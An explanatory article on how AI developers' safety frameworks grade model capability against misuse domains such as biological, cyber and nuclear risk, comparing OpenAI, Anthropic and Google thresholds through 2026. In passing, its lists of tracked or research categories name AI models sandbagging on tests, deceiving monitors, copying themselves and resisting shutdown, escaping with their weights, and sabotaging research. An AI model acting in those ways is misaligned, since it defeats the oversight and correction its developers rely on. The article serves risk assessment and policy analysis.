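# Grids of AI capability levels and misuse domains: biological, cyber and nuclear risk

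## What a grid of capability levels and misuse domains is

A grid of capability levels and misuse domains is a table that describes how much an AI system could help someone who means to do harm. One axis lists capability levels, which are defined stages of what a system can do. The other lists misuse domains, which are types of deliberate harm such as biological or cyber attacks. Each cell briefly describes what a system at that level could do for an attacker in that domain. Several large AI companies build their safety policies around such tables.

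The grids cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, as opposed to an accident or a model acting against its user's wishes. Much of the concern is about cyber attacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety policies of the industry body's member companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every member's policy covered at least two of three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI itself.

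An analyst needs a threat model to write a sensible cell. The threat model describes who might cause the harm, by what general route, and where AI would matter. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask what an AI model might contribute, or they can start from what models can do and project how someone might abuse those capabilities. According to the Forum, good threat modelling usually does both.

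Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with a stated baseline of other resources, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the model. For example, a chatbot that explains textbook microbiology gives very little uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

A threshold is the capability at which a system enters a higher level and its developer has to take further action. Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse or theft of a model: training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who can access it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place.

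### How it differs from a risk list and a risk matrix

A catalogue of AI risks covers a much wider range of risks than a grid. As of March 2025, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) listed 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination and privacy to environmental harm. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A user can combine the two schemes into a table, but neither axis measures a system's capability, so an entry is the same for a weak model as for a strong one.

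The proportions differ too. Cyber attacks, weapons of every type and mass harm make up most of a misuse grid, but in the repository they share one of 24 subdomains. That subdomain holds 5% of the risks in the database, although 57% of the source documents mention it. The repository is useful for checking whether a kind of harm has been overlooked, but it has no way to record that this year's model crossed a capability threshold that last year's did not.

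The risk matrix is more similar to these grids. Safety engineers and emergency planners use it to plot likelihood against severity, so a once-a-century flood that submerges a town goes in one square and a common minor injury in another. The method has flaws even with good data, and the data for frontier AI are mostly poor. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates of components, while estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and the available numbers often come from consulting experts.

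A capability grid replaces both of those axes with what the system enables a person to do, which is easier to test. This capability is only one factor in how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a model could help someone with basic biology training to create a biological threat. Whether an attack follows depends on whether such a person exists and wants to carry one out, whether they can get materials and equipment, whether the model's safeguards stop them, and whether the police notice. How many people it hurts depends partly on the public health response. The grid's cells include none of these other factors, so a high rating is not a forecast of an attack. Two models with the same rating can also have very different residual risk if one is protected by account checks and monitoring while anyone can download the other.

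Developers consider severity earlier, when they choose the domains. The Forum's criteria for including a risk are that its harm could be severe and large in scale, that a credible (though possibly unlikely) path leads to it, that the model adds something beyond existing tools, and that the damage could be sudden or irreversible.

### OpenAI's scorecard of December 2023

OpenAI published the first prominent grid in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The grid had four domains and four levels, and nearly all of its sixteen cells had a definition and a rationale for drawing the line there. The definitions, in shortened form, were as follows.

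| Level | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with non-programming work such as translation | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Matches a low-quality article | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Makes operators much faster at key tasks, for example by more than a factor of two | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Matches typical human writing or conversation | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks |
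| High | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Matches a person able to sway a whole country | Completes open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across all software, or devises and runs novel attacks from a bare goal | Helps anyone create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel one, or automates the whole process | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research alone |

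In the CBRN column, the levels differ mainly in whom the model can help: at Medium, experts; at High, people who have taken an introductory course; and at Critical, anyone. In the cybersecurity column, they differ mostly in how much of the work the model does without a person.

OpenAI kept the domains separate because abilities may improve at different rates. Its commitments would take effect as soon as the level rose in any one domain. The separation also let it test a version of the model tuned for the worst case in each domain, assign specialists to each, and target safeguards narrowly enough not to restrict other uses. The company conceded that the domains interact and that it had grouped some of them for operational convenience. It called its estimates of the levels from Medium upwards "speculative".

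To rate models against the sixteen definitions, OpenAI designed a scorecard with one line per domain, giving the level before and after safeguards. The 2023 version was a mock-up that OpenAI labelled illustrative, with the letters X and Y in place of test scores, so it is not evidence about any real model. It showed cybersecurity and CBRN at Low both before and after safeguards, and persuasion and autonomy at Medium before and Low after. A fifth line, for "unknown unknowns", was reserved for risks that nobody had yet identified.

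The mock-up shows how a rating was meant to be based on uplift. In one sample test, biologists with doctorates attempt a written task with either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. If the model doesn't improve their success rate, the result supports a rating of Low.

OpenAI's first version somewhat confusingly called the stages "risk levels", although their definitions describe what a model can do and leave out the likelihood of harm. The rating after safeguards comes closer to risk in the ordinary sense. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls its columns areas of "frontier capability", which is a better description.

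### A profile from November 2026

The 2025 revision also changed the columns. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework. It made nuclear and radiological capability a "research category", its label for areas that could pose severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The three remaining tracked domains structure OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published on 17 November 2026 with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's overall assessment in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same ratings.

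| Domain | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |
| Nuclear and radiological | No rating | No rating |

A model's profile is a set of ratings like this, one per domain. The two models' profiles differ only in AI self-improvement, where Astra is rated High and Sol falls short of that level. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating in that domain. AI self-improvement isn't strictly a form of misuse, since the worry is that AI could speed up the development of more capable AI, but developers tend to track it in the same table.

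In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on new test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security holes and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction, even in many systems with strong defences. The 2023 cell set the threshold for Critical at all software projects, so the meaning of the term has changed.

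A company may release a model it rates Critical because the rating describes the model's capabilities, while the decision to release also takes safeguards into account. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, more resistance to attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, and tighter internal security around the model. The profile doesn't include an assessment of whether those measures are enough.

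A model can lack a High rating in the table for two different reasons. Sol's "Below High" means that OpenAI assessed the model and concluded that it did not reach that level. The nuclear line is blank because the card does not track a nuclear category, so the blank does not mean that OpenAI rated the risk Low. OpenAI uses a different set of domains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework keeps CBRN, which includes nuclear risk, as a single category and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

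Ratings near a boundary also involve judgement. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, thought the GPT-6.2 models probably did not deserve a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident.

### What the table is for

A table is useful for threat analysis because it makes gaps visible. Readers of a long safety report in prose may not notice that it omits nuclear risk, but if they see an empty row for it in a table, they will immediately ask why. The risk might be small, nobody might have a good test for it, or someone else might be responsible for the work.

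A grid also makes a developer define dangerous capability levels before it has test results. A company that set these definitions only after testing a new model would have a commercial reason to place the threshold just above that model's capabilities. OpenAI noted in August 2026 that it had first published its framework well before models came near these levels, as a guide to measuring progress and planning its response. This worked reasonably well in cybersecurity, where a written description of Critical existed for more than two and a half years before any OpenAI model reached that level. But a grid only partly constrains a developer. OpenAI rewrote its grid in April 2025, and nothing in the format stops a developer from moving a threshold as a model approaches it.

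The last use of a grid is to help developers prepare safeguards in advance. Some safeguards, especially security against theft of a model's weights, take so long to build that work has to start before a model crosses a threshold. In 2023, OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a more effective prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company then has to stop training that model until mitigations bring the risk back down to High, and has to tighten security against the new kinds of thief the model would attract. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure and considers it particularly valuable for risks that have not yet materialised, because it sets concrete conditions for increasing protection. Test results for today's models are not enough to set those conditions,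 so someone also has to describe the next level before any model reaches it.

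## What counts as a capability level

Writers have used "capability level" in three senses. A level can be a stage of general ability, not tied to any particular harm. It can be a step on a single safety scale that covers every domain, which is how Anthropic began. Or it can be a step on a scale made for one domain, like the columns of OpenAI's 2023 scorecard. A model can rank high in one sense and low in another, so "Level 3" means little unless the writer names the scale.

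### Levels of general ability

The best-known scale of general AI ability is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The levels run from 0, which involves no AI, to 5, which outperforms every human. Level 1, "Emerging", matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require performance at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. The scheme is also a grid, but its two columns are breadths of ability, "narrow" and "general", instead of types of harm.

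Morris and colleagues give a general system the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 they judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were at Level 2 for short essays and simple coding but at Level 1 for most other tasks, so they rated them Level 1 overall. This rule is sensible for tracking progress towards AGI but poor for spotting danger, because an attacker needs help only with particular tasks. They similarly warned that a system may be dangerous if it acquires strong chemical engineering knowledge before strong ethical reasoning, and they wanted developers to publish each model's mixture of levels. They didn't settle which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, so two analysts could apply the scheme to the same model and disagree.

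Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of breadth instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, replaced the single rank with separate scores for ten mental faculties, among them memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. None of the ten faculties corresponds to a misuse domain, and Burnell and colleagues warn that such tests can't replace testing a system on the actual work it will do.

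Regulators often use a cruder measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can count operations without testing the model, and can estimate the total before training begins. But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A compute cut-off is useful for deciding which models a law covers, but it sorts them into only two groups and can't distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at hacking.

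Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures outputs instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

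where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, even though no model has taken every test.

The scale has no natural zero. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls an index value, taken alone, "an abstract number". A high value doesn't guarantee good performance outside the benchmarks. Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee,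 including the two at the top of the index. No value on the scale marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, and setting that point would require testing for the danger itself.

### One ladder for every domain

Anthropic tried a shared scale in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to match containment to the germs they handle. Each ASL paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections a model at that level needed. Anthropic placed the leading models of 2023 at ASL-2. The scale's appeal was its simplicity, since staff could tell from one label how dangerous a model was and how well they had to guard it.

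The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company moved away from the ladder in stages. In October 2024 it stopped applying ASLs to models and kept the term only for groups of safeguards. Separate "capability thresholds" then determined which safeguards a model needed, so that Anthropic could respond to a specific ability instead of assigning the whole model to a broad category.

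When capabilities shared one scale, a result on autonomy could move a model up to a level whose protections it didn't need, as another change in the same revision shows. The old policy had treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic now believed that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protection, so it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

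In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next ASL by the time it had built a model at the current one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A footnote it amended that May gives an example. By then, the ASL-3 security standard applied to two thresholds with different threat models. For CBRN, the concern was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, more probably by jailbreaking it than by stealing it. For automated AI research, the concern was sabotage by the AI inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

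In version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic stopped specifying further ASLs and dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions set out protections for two levels beyond current capabilities, although Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Anthropic says it stopped because a fixed list of controls for future levels is "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe what a developer should have to argue about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place.

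Requiring a "strong argument" for safety is more flexible than requiring a list of controls, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the strength of an argument is partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. Still, the vagueness of ASL-4 suggests that the top of the old scale was less definite than its numbering implied.

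### Separate scales, and how many steps they need

OpenAI gave each domain its own scale from the start, so its revisions have changed the number of levels. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below in every domain, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A change in rating therefore had consequences when it went from Medium to High or from High to Critical, but not from Low to Medium.

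In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium capability levels because they "were not operationally involved" in the work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the two remaining levels, High and Critical, as thresholds that trigger specific commitments. High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires adequate safeguards before release. Critical means a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

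Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had been useful for thinking, even if they triggered no action, because they let readers place a model on a rough scale from 0 (no danger) to 4 (critical). He has a point, since "Below High" covers both a model that can barely write a sentence and one that will reach High after another month of training. Readers who want to know whether a model is nearing the threshold have to look for test scores elsewhere in the system card.

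OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI explains the tiers as concrete descriptions of what a model might do or help someone do, but gives no reason for choosing three beyond the document's legal purpose. The wording suggests that OpenAI kept its High and Critical levels from 2025 as Tiers 2 and 3, and used Tier 1 for what falls below them. The CBRN definitions for Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the 2025 ones almost word for word, and the cyber definitions come close. Tier 1 for CBRN combines a minimal advantage over search engines with minor help to experts, which is roughly the old Low and Medium levels together.

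The number of levels went from four to two to three, but the number of boundaries that matter stayed at two. Two boundaries divide a scale into three regions, and OpenAI has sometimes named the boundaries and sometimes the regions. A bigger problem is that neither the 2025 framework nor the tier system defines anything above Critical or Tier 3. OpenAI has already released models rated Critical in cybersecurity, and the scale can't distinguish them from much stronger successors.

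Google DeepMind started with fewer steps. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* dates to May 2024, set "Critical Capability Levels" for each domain. To define one, analysts identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current edition, has one such level each for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, so for most of the framework's history each of these scales was a yes-or-no test.

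In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It wants to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). So far there is one tracked level for CBRN and another for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight. There are none for cyber or harmful manipulation. Google also uses "alert thresholds" slightly below a critical level, but these are a safety margin for testing and don't describe a lesser harm.

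An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the tracked levels as an improvement but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement. The tracked levels resemble the lower levels that OpenAI had just dropped, but Google attached requirements to them. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of its residual risk, and a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. OpenAI's Low and Medium levels had no such requirements.

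### What the steps measure

A model can become more dangerous by helping less skilled people, by helping someone make something new, or by doing more of the work without people. Helping the less skilled increases the number of possible attackers. Novelty weakens defences built against known threats. Automation removes the need to recruit and coordinate a team, and lets one attacker run many operations at once. Published levels combine these different quantities freely, as the shortened definitions below show.

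| Level | Person or group helped | Novelty of the result | Independence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with basic technical training | Known threats | Not part of the definition |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, on one route | A highly dangerous new threat, on the same route | The whole process without human intervention, on the other route |
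| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Not required | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Not specified | Unknown flaws, or new attack strategies | No human intervention, or only a broad goal from a human |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not new | Not part of the definition |
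| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | New | Substitutes for scarce, world-leading specialists |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's biological scale measures different things at its High and Critical levels. High is about novices and known threats. A system reaches Critical either by helping an expert create a new threat or by doing everything itself, even if the threat is a known one. A system could in principle help an expert create a new threat while being nearly useless to a novice. It would then meet the definition of Critical but not of High, even though the levels are supposed to build on one another.

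Anthropic names its two weapons thresholds by whether the weapons are novel, but the thresholds also differ in the people they describe. The one for non-novel weapons describes people with a basic background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. In cyber, OpenAI's newer Tier 2 lists small organisations as the beneficiaries, unlike its 2025 levels.

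Google's tracked and critical levels for CBRN both describe uplift to low- and medium-resourced actors, but they differ in the scale of harm that would result. This keeps the levels in a clear order, unlike OpenAI's either-or definitions. However, while a test can show whether a novice completes a task with a model's help, nobody can directly test how much harm to expect as a result, so Google's analysts have to judge that.

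Mixing these criteria in one definition is defensible, because any of them can make a system dangerous and a definition joined by "or" catches whichever comes first. A scale that measured only the skill of the person being helped would miss a system that needs no person. But a rating on a mixed scale doesn't show why a model received it, and different reasons call for different responses. Account checks may stop a novice, for instance, but they are a weaker barrier against a well-funded team with plausible credentials. Morris and colleagues avoided part of this problem by putting autonomy on a separate six-step scale, reasoning that designers and users choose how much independence to give a system. Misuse scales can't separate autonomy so neatly, because an attacker will choose whatever level does the most damage.

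### Whether one ladder would do

A single scale would be much easier for governments and the public to follow than several scales that each measure different things.

1. A model's abilities tend to rise together, so one number captures most of the difference between models.
2. Attackers would need help with tasks that draw on those same abilities, such as reasoning, scientific knowledge, coding and planning.
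3. It follows that a model with a higher general score is at least as useful to attackers in every domain.
4. Every domain becomes dangerous at about the same general score, and calls for about the same safeguards when it does.
5. Therefore one ladder of general capability can set the safeguards for all misuse domains.

AI abilities largely rise together over long periods. Epoch AI can usefully put 41 benchmarks on one scale only because scores on them are related. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", varying so widely between tasks that a single metric is hard to use. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to rank every test by one kind of difficulty. It tries a version of the index with four skills instead.

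The limits of a general score are clearest when models are similar in strength. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, the order reverses, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A general score can distinguish a model from its predecessor of two years ago, but release decisions usually concern models that are much closer in strength.

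The idea that attackers need general abilities also has decent support. Google expects its risk assessments to involve agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding in every domain. But some obstacles to an attack are physical. For example, better reasoning doesn't supply the materials for a nuclear weapon.

The argument depends on its weakest premise, that every domain becomes dangerous at the same score. Even if general capability perfectly predicted usefulness to attackers, each domain could become dangerous at a different score, just as one thermometer shows water and alcohol boiling at different temperatures. Anthropic ran into this problem when it found that its thresholds did not fall into groups.

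Specialised biological tools are an even harder case, because they have almost no general ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, can't hold a conversation or write a program. Morris and colleagues placed it at Level 5 among narrow systems because it performed its one task better than the world's top scientists. At the time, they placed ChatGPT at Level 1 among general systems. AlphaFold shows that a system can be superhuman at a biological task that a general scale doesn't measure, though AlphaFold itself is not an example of a dangerous system.

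The single ladder can be defended as meant only for general-purpose models, but it then has no place for biological design tools. Company policies do limit their scope this way. Google, for example, defines frontier models partly by their generality. The EU's compute presumption also applies only to general-purpose models. But a general model can operate a specialised one, so rating the general model alone would miss what the two can do together. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and OpenAI's Critical level in biology explicitly allows for a model with tools and equipment attached.

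A single ladder of capability levels would also lose information that a safeguards team needs, whatever rule it used to combine the ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology but different ratings in AI self-improvement. Placing each model by its highest rating would put both at Critical and hide this difference. Placing them by their lowest rating would put Sol below High, despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity.

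These two profiles undermine the idea that the domains become dangerous together, but they don't refute the ranking of models by overall capability. Astra's rating is at least as high as Sol's in each domain, as one would expect if Astra were simply the more capable model. A counterexample to the ranking would need two models, one ahead in biology and the other ahead in cyber. Lee's benchmark scores show this pattern for mathematics and software, with a different model ahead in each, but they are not misuse ratings, and a scale with two thresholds is so coarse that it could easily hide such a pattern.

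General scales have a more modest role in deciding when to reassess a model. When Google trains a model further, it checks the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks to see whether it has changed enough to need another full assessment against the domain thresholds. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements. In both cases, the tests for each domain determine the model's level.

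## Which kinds of misuse get their own column

If every domain needs its own scale, a developer has to decide which domains are worth one. Developers handle most misuse, such as the fraud, spam and harassment that people use AI models for every day, through usage policies, moderation and account bans. They reserve a column for harms so large that they want a threshold and a plan in place before any model has the capability.

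### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published its entry requirements in its April 2025 framework, drawing partly on an earlier one by Meta. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Analysts can "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
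3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, unless the attacker has frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

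The plausibility and severity criteria overlap almost completely, since both require a believable route to severe harm. The other three narrow the list more. An outcome can be net new because it is larger, cheaper or achievable by a different kind of attacker, so an attack that only governments can carry out today would count if AI enabled a small group to do it. The fifth criterion excludes slow harms that people could notice and correct along the way.

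Unlike the other criteria, measurability concerns the state of testing, not the size of the danger. It has a practical purpose, since a threshold that nobody can test for can't reliably trigger anything. But it also means that a very dangerous capability may lack a column because nobody knows how to measure it.

OpenAI's research categories, its holding list for areas that don't yet meet the criteria, partly make up for this. There are five of them:

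- nuclear and radiological capability
- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- sandbagging, or performing differently on safety tests than in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model

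Only nuclear and radiological capability is a misuse domain. The others are general abilities and tendencies that could increase several risks or weaken defences against them.

OpenAI commits to much less for research categories than for tracked ones. It measures tracked capabilities for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for each threshold. For research categories, it promises to develop threat models and tests, share summaries where feasible, and review the findings periodically. These categories have no High or Critical level, so a model can't be rated in them.

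The criteria also leave room for discretion. OpenAI describes the process as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on outside experts, government and legal mandates. It explains each change to the categories in a paragraph or two. It doesn't apply each of the five criteria to every candidate in writing, so outsiders often have to guess which criterion a rejected risk failed.

### Google's route from harm to column

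Google chooses its domains with the same backward reasoning it uses to set levels. It starts with a wide range of risks drawn from internal taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research. It then identifies those that could become significant or severe and writes specific scenarios for them. The three resulting misuse domains are CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation.

Google doesn't list measurability or suddenness among its conditions for giving a risk a column, so manipulation gets one even though Google calls research into severe harm from it "nascent" and its own critical level exploratory. Google considers speed later, when it decides how well to protect a model. It reasons that manipulation would do damage more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself, so security measures that greatly hold back innovation aren't justified.

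OpenAI therefore uses the speed of a harm to decide whether to give it a column, while Google uses it to decide how strong the response should be. Google's approach has the advantage that slow harms are still defined and assessed, but it gives outsiders less to check. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* suggests that Google could better justify the levels it has chosen, whereas critics of OpenAI can at least dispute its five criteria.

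### The columns in 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table compares this list with the main company frameworks.

| Framework | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Manipulation | Columns that aren't misuse |
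|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Research category only | Yes | No | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Yes | Yes, without tiers | Loss of control |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Machine-learning research and misalignment |
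| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, split by novelty | No | No | No | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in Anthropic's announcement | AI sabotage and loss of control |

OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice because they keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance, while Google has kept everything in one framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

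Much of the variation comes from how severe a harm has to be before it counts. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Anthropic's voluntary policy has the highest threshold and the fewest misuse columns. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

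Practice is less settled outside these three companies. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that every member covered at least two of CBRN, cyber and autonomy, but that was before Anthropic's rewrite, so the finding is no longer a reliable guide to individual entries. The EU list may make newer frameworks more alike. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, released a free template for safety frameworks that draws mainly on the Code, and a company that uses the template will probably start with the Code's categories.

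### Whether CBRN is one column or several

CBRN groups four kinds of weapon that require quite different materials and skills. OpenAI combined them in 2023, then split off nuclear and radiological capability in 2025, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Its legal framework combines them again, but the definitions of its top two CBRN tiers mention only chemical and biological threats, so a "CBRN Tier 2" rating gives no information about a model's nuclear capability.

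For the combined chemical and biological column, OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but a model that is unusually strong in chemistry could get too low a rating.

OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from its old "model autonomy" category because the risk was distinct and needed different tests. That is a reasonable rule for adding a column, and nuclear weapons should have their own under it. The case for separating chemical from biological weapons is less clear. Anthropic still groups them and instead separates known weapons from novel ones, although Anthropic (2026) names only biological weapons in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments.

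Google's critical level for CBRN covers uplift with any of the four weapon types, so danger from one is enough to trigger a response even though they share a column. But a safeguards team can't tell from the rating alone which weapon to worry about.

### Persuasion

OpenAI dropped its persuasion column in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

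OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criterion they failed, although it referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In the meantime, it would rely on rules against using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and support for standards that show where digital content came from.

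There is a good case for this approach. An influence operation depends heavily on fake accounts, money and an audience, and thousands of mediocre posts may achieve more than one brilliant argument. Testing a model's persuasiveness before release would reveal little about these factors, but a team watching for suspicious accounts might catch the campaign.

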